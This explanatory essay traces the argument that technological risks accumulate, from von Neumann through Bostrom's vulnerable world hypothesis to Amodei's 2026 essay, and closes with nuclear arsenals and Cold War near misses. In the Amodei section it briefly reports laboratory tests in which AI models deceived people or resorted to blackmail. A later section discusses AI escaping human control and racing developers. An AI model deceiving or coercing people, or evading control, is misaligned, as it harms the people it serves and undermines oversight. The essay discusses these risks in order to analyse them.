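# Existential Risk from Accumulated Technology, and What AI Adds to It

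## The argument and where it came from

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or that it permanently loses most of what it could have become. For nearly all of human history, this risk came only from natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. After the first atomic bombs were built in 1945, people might also cause such a catastrophe themselves. Later inventions, above all in biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), have added more ways it could happen. Since the 1950s, scientists, philosophers and engineers have argued that these dangers accumulate because nobody can un-invent a weapon.

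In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Natural extinction risk is low. Asteroids, eruptions and natural diseases are very unlikely to finish humanity off in any given century.
2. Some inventions can devastate civilization.
3. Inventions cannot be undone. The knowledge of how to make them survives, so each new danger adds to the old ones.
4. Institutions, meaning governments, laws, treaties and habits of caution, adapt more slowly than technology changes.
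5. AI speeds up invention, and with it the arrival of new dangers. It also adds a danger of its own, since AI systems might pursue aims that people did not intend and could no longer stop.

If all five premises hold, the total danger grows over time and advanced AI makes it grow faster.

The argument's claims are not equally well supported. The claim that natural risk is low is empirical and has good support, because humans have lived through some 200,000 years of asteroids and eruptions. The claim about devastating inventions is only partly empirical. Thousands of nuclear warheads exist, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one bomb does to a city, but nobody has seen what a full exchange would do to harvests, climate and government. Knowledge tends to persist once it has spread. The claim that the dangers therefore add up is conjecture, because a vaccine, a treaty or a shortage of plutonium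 can reduce an old danger while the knowledge behind it remains. The claim that institutions are slow is a generalization from history, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Researchers can measure whether AI speeds up invention. The claim that people could permanently lose control of AI is a conjecture about systems more capable than today's, though tests on current systems lend it some support.

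### The terms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group, or everyone) and by whether the victims can recover. An existential risk affects everyone and allows no recovery. An engineered disease that left no survivors would qualify, and so would a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed few people. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify under Bostrom's scheme, because humanity could eventually rebuild.

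Bostrom set a lower threshold, civilizational devastation, in a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). An event meets it by killing at least 15 per cent of the world's people or by cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. A pandemic that killed 1.5 billion people would qualify.

A catastrophe that kills billions need not be existential. Suppose a war kills five billion of the world's eight billion people, and the survivors take three centuries to rebuild. The war has devastated civilization, but by definition it is not an existential catastrophe, because civilization recovered. Much of the dispute over technological risk is about recovery. Two people can agree on how many people a nuclear war would kill and still disagree about whether it threatens humanity's future, because they disagree about whether the survivors would rebuild. There is little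 evidence on that question. Industrial life did recover strongly after the world wars, even in the places they hit hardest, but those places had undamaged countries to trade with.

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year is an example. It looks small, but over a century it comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, and over a thousand years to about 63 per cent. The hazard rate also gives "adding up" an exact meaning. If the dangers are independent and each is small, the total rate is very nearly the sum of the separate ones:

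H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Each dangerous invention adds a new risk to the total, and that risk remains unless somebody reduces it. The argument therefore holds only if new risks arrive faster than people can reduce the existing ones.

State risk is risk that continues for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as holding nuclear arsenals. At a constant hazard rate, twenty years in that condition carry nearly twice the danger of ten. Transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as building the first superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task. Taking twice as long over the change does not in itself double the danger, and may reduce it. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry that credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, concludes that there is a standing reason to get out of a state risk quickly,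 but no general presumption for or against speed in a transition. The entry also infers that most existential risk lies in transitions, on the grounds that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made risks, which are larger, tend to be transition risks. That inference is too hasty, because nuclear arsenals are human-made and yet pose a state risk. The argument from accumulated technology is mostly about state risks that build up, and AI adds a large transition risk to these.

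### From von Neumann to Amodei

Most of the argument was in print by 1955. *Fortune* magazine had asked a group of eminent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, under the title "The Fabulous Future". According to The Free Press, one of them, John von Neumann, did not share the optimism. He was a Hungarian-born mathematician who had contributed to the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission.

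In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) worried that technology was running out of room. He thought faster machines and communications had mostly led people to do bigger things over larger areas in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. For two centuries people always had more area to expand into. By 1955 the effects of a new technology could reach any point on the planet, while the world's political units were still of a size that suited older technologies. Even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might now decide a war before the other side could devise a defence.

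Von Neumann thought that banning harmful inventions would not help. He reckoned that useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that even military secrecy keeps them apart for only perhaps five years. A ban would have to last much longer and cover the whole world, since anyone who cheated would gain an advantage. If the world had an authority strong enough to enforce such a ban, nations would already have solved the problem the ban was meant to address.

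Von Neumann's specific forecasts have held up less well than this reasoning. He thought energy might be almost free within a few decades, and he expected people to control the climate deliberately, which he feared countries would use as a weapon. Neither has happened. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and put his hope in a long sequence of small, correct decisions, because humanity had come through similar tests before. He may have been more pessimistic in private. Bostrom passes on a report that von Neumann thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

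The astronomer Carl Sagan approached the question through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an essay from the late 1970s, he estimated that the galaxy has around a million technical civilizations, but admitted that such figures are little better than guesses. The estimate depends partly on how long a technical civilization lasts, and the only known example, humanity, is still going. A radio signal mattered so much to him because any civilization that humans could hear would probably be far more advanced than humanity, so a single message, even before anyone decoded it, would show that a species can survive what he called "technological adolescence". Some scientists suspected from the silence that such civilizations destroy themselves. Sagan reasonably thought this premature, since astronomers had by then checked fewer than 1,000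 stars, about a thousandth of the search he thought necessary. He had turned von Neumann's crisis of one century into a general question about what happens to species that develop technology, though he had no data to answer it. In his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*, he called the dangerous period the "time of perils".

Sagan also argued, in a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article called *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe with survivors because it would cancel all the generations to come. He estimated that this made the stakes about a million times greater than in a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit similarly compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see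 a bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for a very long time and the surviving 1 per cent could give rise to nearly all the people who will ever live. This judgement depends on caring about people who do not exist yet, and on the survivors managing to recover. A reader who gives future people little weight can dread nuclear war as much as Parfit did and still see no reason to treat existential risk as a special category.

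Von Neumann had written about states, but *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) focused on the danger from individuals. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed out that nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, while genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might require neither. Knowledge alone could be enough to use them. Their products might also copy themselves, which a bomb cannot do, and companies were doing most of the development, openly and for profit.

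Joy's remedy was relinquishment: people should give up certain lines of research. His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had abandoned without waiting for anyone else, partly because others could easily copy whatever it developed. An international ban followed in 1972. This counts only partly against von Neumann's view that restraint is hopeless, because the United States gave up the weapons but continued biological research. Joy himself conceded that the newer technologies do not divide cleanly into civilian and military uses, which had been von Neumann's point. Joy also thought that a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not happened.

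Besides defining existential risk, Bostrom's 2002 paper explains why ordinary ways of managing risk fail against it. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and reactor accidents by suffering them and then changing the rules, which is impossible after extinction. Protection is also a global public good that benefits every country whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to spend too little. Bostrom's account weakens von Neumann's consolation that humanity had come through similar tests before, because the tests it passed were by definition survivable, and most could not have killed everyone anyway.

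Bostrom also held that a risk can be real even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but they were not certain of that at the time, and people have to decide based on what they know. The same standard allows a good deal of speculation. Bostrom tentatively ranked sudden extinction scenarios, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we live in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

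Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the subject to a wide readership in *Our Final Century* (2003). The book covers error as thoroughly as terrorism, because a careless laboratory might release dangerous material that a terrorist would have to steal. Rees gave present civilization no better than an even chance of lasting to 2100. People often misquote this as an estimate of the risk of human extinction.

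The fullest modern statement is by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) divided existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and an inescapable dystopia. He also stated the premise about slow institutions most bluntly, writing that humanity's power has grown enormously and its wisdom "only falteringly, if at all". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that the risks people pose to themselves first exceeded the natural background risk with the atomic bomb. He also described risk factors, which might not destroy humanity themselves but make other disasters more likely. His main example was great-power war, and he guessed that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century.

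Ord does not think technology has been bad on balance. He told Fitch that its benefits have far exceeded its everyday risks, and that the trouble lies with rare and extreme outcomes, because there have been too few generations of rapid progress to know what a once-a-century event looks like. People have grown steadily richer and longer-lived, which is the usual reply to the argument, but a few good centuries reveal little about an event that might come once in ten centuries. In *The Precipice revisited*, a lecture updating the book, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling while the risk of nuclear war had risen.

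In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied Sagan's question to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. It begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilization. She says she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei writes that he wishes humanity had the answer now. The AI he has in mind is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear if such a country appeared.

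Amodei lists five dangers: AI systems might act on aims of their own, terrorists might use them to kill on a large scale, a government or company might use them to seize power, they might wreck the economy, and the speed of change might do harm that nobody foresees. Part of this is the older argument on a shorter timescale. Amodei quotes Joy at length on terrorism, and his worry about speed is close to von Neumann's. Joy and Bostrom had also forecast that the invention itself might turn on its makers, but Amodei could point to laboratory tests in which AI models, including his own company's, deceived people or resorted to blackmail. He does not think disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and he says the odds are good if people act carefully.

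Amodei also agrees with von Neumann that nobody can stop the technology, for much the same reason, that whoever held back would lose to whoever did not. Both men had a stake in that conclusion, von Neumann as a weapons adviser and Amodei as the head of a company that sells AI. But Amodei thinks democracies could gain a few years by denying advanced chips to authoritarian states.

At the end of the essay, Amodei returns to Sagan and imagines the story playing out on thousands of worlds, where each species that survives industrialization and nuclear weapons then faces AI as "the hardest and final challenge". The premises don't imply that it would be the final one. Nuclear warheads and the knowledge of how to make new diseases would still exist afterwards, and a civilization that had learned to invent faster would presumably keep inventing. Amodei hopes that AI people could trust would help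 them foresee and prevent later dangers, but he says this is not guaranteed.

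## Four ways a technology can endanger civilization

Whether more inventions mean more danger depends on what kinds of things people invent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that holds every possible technology and idea. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are somewhat harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, mostly white and none black. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that anyone's technology policy was especially careful or wise.

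### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

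Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, and that would have spread the secret. Suppose he had reached President Roosevelt, as he really did with Einstein's help, and Roosevelt had banned nuclear physics. The government would have had to close university departments without giving a reason, and their former students would have tried to guess it. Some would have guessed right, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently.

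In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, using paid informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic version, law and order collapses and the explosions stop only when society is too ruined to build another bomb, though the survivors would still remember how to make one.

This story can end badly even if nobody in it is unusually stupid. In the real world, plutonium and enriched uranium were hard to make, which protected people in a way that no government of the time could have.

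### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

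- Preventive policing is limited. No state can watch its people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

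Bostrom's death threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of the world's population, is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. His economic threshold also far exceeds the losses of the Great Depression, when world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom set these thresholds below extinction because he wanted to know what could justify drastic changes in how people govern the world, and he thought a catastrophe well short of extinction might.

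The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because a period of vulnerability can end, for instance when somebody invents an affordable protection. Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. It would also be very hard to refute, because he sets no date, so no run of harmless inventions, however long, could disprove it. The more useful part of the paper describes four ways a black ball could do its damage.

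### Destruction within reach of small groups (Type-1)

Easy nukes are the model for this type. In it, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the small minority of people who would use it to cause mass destruction, makes devastation extremely likely. Their reasons might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. Almost everyone would refuse to destroy a city, but if hundreds of millions of people could do it, some of them would.

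The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still endanger civilization. Bostrom compares three cases. If anyone could make a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, it might not be, because most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could use that year to make a disease that would kill billions after a single release, the world would be vulnerable, because only one such group would have to succeed.

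Rough arithmetic shows how steep this trade-off is. Devastation, at 15 per cent of eight billion people, means 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million, and each of these people who has the means carries out one successful attack. If an attack kills a million people, devastation takes 1,200 attacks, so about 1.2 billion people would need to have the means. If an attack kills 1.2 billion people, one is enough, and the chance of at least one reaches 95 per cent once three million people have the means. A weapon that only trained specialists can make may therefore be as dangerous as one that anybody can make, provided that it spreads by itself after release.

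Once many people hold such a weapon, accidents are a danger as well as malice. Torres (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined a world of ten billion people in which 500 each have a "doomsday button" and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that none of them does so in a decade is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real operators would presumably add safety catches, but the example shows that a level of care that seems high for one person can be far too low for 500.

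Ordinary protections work only partly against this type. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. Governments can guard a rare material such as plutonium, but not one as common as glass. Screening the staff of specialist laboratories could help for the first few years, until the technique becomes easy enough for outsiders to use. Bostrom concludes that only a state able to catch attackers before they act could protect against every technology of this type, which would take far more surveillance than any country has now.

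### Incentives for the powerful (Type-2a)

In this type, only a few people, usually the leaders of states, can cause devastation. Their motives are ordinary, and they stand to gain by using the technology or lose by holding back.

Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If missile submarines were easy to track, launches were hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, the side that struck first would destroy the other and suffer fairly little damage itself.

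Fear could then start a war that neither side wanted. Let *p* be a government's estimate of the probability that it will be attacked, *L* its loss if attacked, and *s* its loss if it strikes first. The expected loss from waiting is *pL*, so striking first looks better whenever *p* is greater than *s/L*. If the enemy is sure to retaliate, *s* is nearly as large as *L*, and a first strike makes sense only to a government that is almost certain of being attacked. If striking first is safe, *s/L* might be a tenth, and a probability of attack slightly above one in ten is enough to make striking first look better. The other side can make the same calculation, which gives each more reason to suspect the other.

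Bostrom also includes cases where powerful people impose a risk of harm on everyone, rather than a certain harm. Suppose the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had found a 1 per cent chance that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to be sure either way. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

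Domestic surveillance does little against this type of danger and may make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their own people. But because so few people make the decisions, a change of attitude in two or three governments could help a great deal. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries as friendly as Finland and Sweden. Bostrom's general remedy is global governance strong enough to bind states even on matters of national security.

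### Small harms that add up (Type-2b)

Sometimes nobody can devastate civilization alone, but a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, everyday activities such as driving to work and heating homes might warm it by 15 or 20 degrees this century instead of about three.

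Appeals to conscience would probably not be enough. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of them, given how little most people donate to global charity. A moral campaign that doubled the saving needed to tempt them, say from 1 to 2 per cent, would prevent disaster only if the actual saving fell between those two figures.

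Laws and taxes are a better answer. Because the harm builds up slowly, a government can fine polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape. The hard part is getting enough governments to impose the rules, because each country gains if the others bear the cost.

### Hidden accidents (Type-0)

In the last type, someone without bad motives or bad incentives tries out a technology that carries a danger nobody has recognized. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that sets off a self-sustaining conversion of ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible. Bostrom is more worried about a mistake in such a calculation, like the one that led American scientists to underestimate the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb by more than half.

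He applies this label only where coordination would not have helped, because everyone in charge believed the benefits outweighed the risks and would have gone ahead anyway. In the story of the 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, by contrast, the scientists know about the danger and go ahead because they are racing Germany.

More careful checking by the first developers could prevent such an accident, but it would achieve little if less careful people soon obtained the same technology. A treaty would not help either if none of its signatories suspected the danger.

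### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom's urn is a poor model of invention because it treats discovery as essentially random, whereas engineers develop each technology from earlier ones in steps they can explain. He proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who needs a good idea of what the parts do and which tend to fail, but not the manufacturer's full documentation. In his view, surveillance and policing deal with a dangerous technology only after it has arrived.

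Bostrom had conceded part of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour, and strings that tie some of them together. The hypothesis does not depend on randomness, since it concerns what people will eventually be able to do, in whatever order they learn to do it. A map would show where the danger lies, but the present world order has no reliable way to keep everyone away from it. The map could also guide attackers, which was Szilard's problem in the story of easy nukes. Ćirković mentions that H. G. Wells predicted nuclear warfare in a novel of 1914, and that the novel inspired Szilard. Nineteen years of warning did not prevent the discovery. A map would be most useful where a few laboratories or funders control a line of research and are willing to drop it.

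Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule enlarges the apocalyptic residual. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Heavy surveillance might therefore create some of the people it was meant to catch. This is a reasonable worry, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Ye's main ally in the book is an American billionaire who was turned against humanity by radical environmentalism rather than totalitarian rule.

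Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would also remove only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. Nobody knows how many attackers devastation would take, because a future weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. That range spans about four powers of ten, and halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 7 per cent of the range.

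The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, estimated how strongly centuries of harmless invention count against the hypothesis. He put the number of balls drawn so far at between 220 million and a billion, counting patents, scientific papers and an allowance for everything unrecorded. If every invention carried the same risk, and civilization had at least an even chance of getting this far, then the chance of catastrophe per 100,000 inventions could be no more than about 0.03 per cent on the lower count, or 0.007 per cent on the higher. But Tabarrok also calculated that by 2200 people might be making three billion inventions a year, and at the smaller of those two risks civilization would have only about a 12 per cent chance of surviving a single such year. He admits that the assumption of constant risk is suspect. The safe record shows that black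 balls are rare among the inventions people have made so far, but it is weak evidence about whether the urn contains any, partly because nobody would be around to record a draw that had killed everyone.

Tabarrok mainly criticizes the case for stronger global control. He points out that states have come closer than anyone else to killing on the scale Bostrom has in mind. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world government with total surveillance would have strong reasons to crush dissent, hold back any technology that threatened its position, and build the most dangerous weapons for itself. He would rather rely on antidotes, such as better vaccines and protective equipment, which might defeat an engineered disease without mass surveillance.

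This is a strong warning about world government, but Bostrom does not deny it. He offers the hypothesis as one reason for such powers, to be weighed against other reasons, and he lists despotism among the dangers. The warning also does not count against the hypothesis itself, because the world could be vulnerable and have no safe remedy. The argument from antidotes does bear on the hypothesis, since civilization would be safe if every dangerous technology had an antidote that arrived in time. One reader replied to Tabarrok that inventing a protection is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Bostrom adds that in some fields attack might keep its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

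Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), thinks this way of talking blames the wrong people. *Agents of Doom*, his article for the BBC, traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power" (as quoted by CSER). His later book, *Goliath's Curse*, gives the historical case. Wismayer's profile of Kemp, *Humanity's Endgame*, describes his view that states grew out of hierarchies in which one group dominated others by violence. Such hierarchies tend to promote narcissists and psychopaths, and one aggressive state pushes its neighbours into an arms race.

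Kemp argues that people in general are not the problem. As evidence, he cites a survey of almost 3,000 Stone Age skeletons from more than 400 sites, in which two anthropologists found only one case of mass conflict. Bostrom had mentioned the Easter Islanders as a small society that may have ruined itself by cutting down its forests, but Wismayer reports that later research has debunked that story.

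Kemp is largely right about who holds the means of destruction today. Ordinary people have no say in whether two nuclear powers go to war. His point fits the type in which incentives lead the powerful to cause destruction. But if Kemp is right, better rulers and less secrecy would remove much of the danger, whereas Bostrom's view implies that a decent leader who feared the enemy could safely strike first would be under nearly the same pressure as a bad one.

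Kemp's account works less well for weapons within reach of small groups. A population that is peaceful on average can still include one violent person in a million. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought nuclear and biological weapons, was neither a state nor a large corporation. But powerful institutions usually develop a dangerous technique before individuals can use it, so controls on those institutions could delay its spread.

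Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer have also criticized the field's methods. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that its dominant approach sorts risks into arbitrary categories and recommends dangerous countermeasures that governments could misuse. Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that it seems committed to technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along its own course whatever people choose. But Bostrom's hypothesis applies only if development continues, and he urges researchers to leave some things alone, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. His four types overlap, but they are not arbitrary, because he sorts dangers by who acts and why, and the choice of countermeasure depends on both.

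### Where AI fits

AI could belong to any of the four types, depending on how it does harm. It would contribute to the first if it helped individuals make weapons that once required a team of specialists. In the arithmetic above, it would raise the number of people who have the means.

AI could also change the incentives of the powerful. Bostrom notes that AI, together with drones and better sensors, threatens to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. He sees the same kind of danger in a race to build superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and finds that each does better by pausing if both expect great enough harm from a superintelligence with the wrong aims. Under other conditions,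 especially when the rivals are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome.

Harm could build up gradually if companies and governments each handed a few more decisions to AI systems to save money, until people could no longer take back control of those decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes dependence on AI and interactions among many systems among the possible causes of catastrophe, along with a single "rogue AI". Developers might also release a system they all wrongly believed to be safe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that it will be hard or impossible to tell whether a highly advanced system is about to escape human control.

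Loss of control over AI resembles a hidden accident, except that developers such as Amodei have described the danger publicly. Bostrom's test is whether developers would still go ahead if they could all agree to wait. If they would wait, the problem is the race between them, and an agreement that each side could verify might solve it. If they would go ahead anyway because they thought their systems were safe, an agreement would not help, and safety would depend on the quality of their tests.

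In one respect, AI fits none of the types well. Bostrom assumes that actors have a recognizably human range of motives, and most of the countermeasures he considers, from arrest to arms treaties, work by influencing or restraining people. An AI system with its own aims would be another actor, and it might not be deterred by prison or retaliation.

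## Nuclear weapons and the danger held by states

Nuclear weapons are the best test of the claim that dangerous inventions pile up, because people have lived with them for eighty years. Nobody has forgotten how to build one, and nine states now have them.

### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. Each side then wanted enough weapons to hit back after a surprise attack. Neither could be sure how many would survive, so each built extras as a precaution, and the other saw these as a threat and built more. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running tally, estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and stood at about 12,187 at the start of 2026.

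| State | All warheads | Available to the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 370 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83 per cent, mostly in the 1990s. This counts against the simplest version of the accumulation argument, since governments gave up about 58,000 warheads that they knew how to make. The reduction can also be reversed. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

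The last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals has also ended. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (long-range weapons ready on missiles or at bomber bases) until it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. An American official then denied there was any "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, RFE/RL reported.

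Such restraint is fragile because neither side can check it. Putin's offer did not include verification, and even in the treaty's last years the Americans could not be sure of Russian numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official compliance report for 2024, which found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". Both countries also have spare warheads they could load onto existing missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 1,900 warheads in reserve and Russia about 800 long-range warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, nonetheless warned the Senate that Russia might load its warheads faster.

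The American government wants a new treaty that covers Russia's short-range weapons and includes China. China answers that the United States and Russia, which have the most warheads, should cut first. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared, as the five long-standing nuclear powers had in 2022, that a nuclear war "must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). There were still no arms negotiations in any format in December, as Daryl Kimball complained in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

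### Why a first strike is a bad bet

The likelihood of war depends less on the number of warheads than on whether a government could expect to attack without suffering retaliation, so having fewer warheads does not automatically make war less likely. States protect their ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, mainly by hiding weapons in submarines and on trucks, or by burying missiles in hardened silos.

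Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the chance for each submarine is 50 per cent, the chance of sinking all ten is about one in a thousand. The enemy needs to sink all ten because a single submarine can destroy dozens of cities. A British one carries about 40 warheads.

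The calculation assumes that each submarine's fate is independent of the others', but a new way of detecting submarines might work against all of them at once. Small forces are also much more exposed than large ones. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy with the same 90 per cent chance would need to succeed only once.

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can plan to launch them before the enemy's warheads land. Roughly 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are on high alert, ready for use at short notice. For silo-based missiles, this readiness makes a successful surprise attack harder but leaves leaders very little time to find out that an alarm is false.

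### Near misses

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the air was foul and the batteries were nearly flat. Vadim Orlov, a signals-intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. In the popular version, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused his consent and prevented a nuclear war.

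In Orlov's own account, Savitsky mastered his temper, consulted both Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Other veterans of the mission have doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all. It is also uncertain what would have followed a launch. A nuclear explosion at sea would have put John F. Kennedy under great pressure to retaliate, but it would not have forced him to attack the Soviet Union. Nobody disputes, however, that Soviet commanders had left a nuclear weapon with exhausted men who could not ask anyone whether there was a war on.

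Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. He reported the warnings as a false alarm because the system was new, ground radar showed nothing, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered as rocket exhaust on the satellites' sensors.

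Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and historians disagree about what his superiors would have done with a different report. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would ever have decided to launch on the basis of a single warning system. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the danger was real. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and in his view the whole Soviet system was primed to expect an attack and retaliate quickly.

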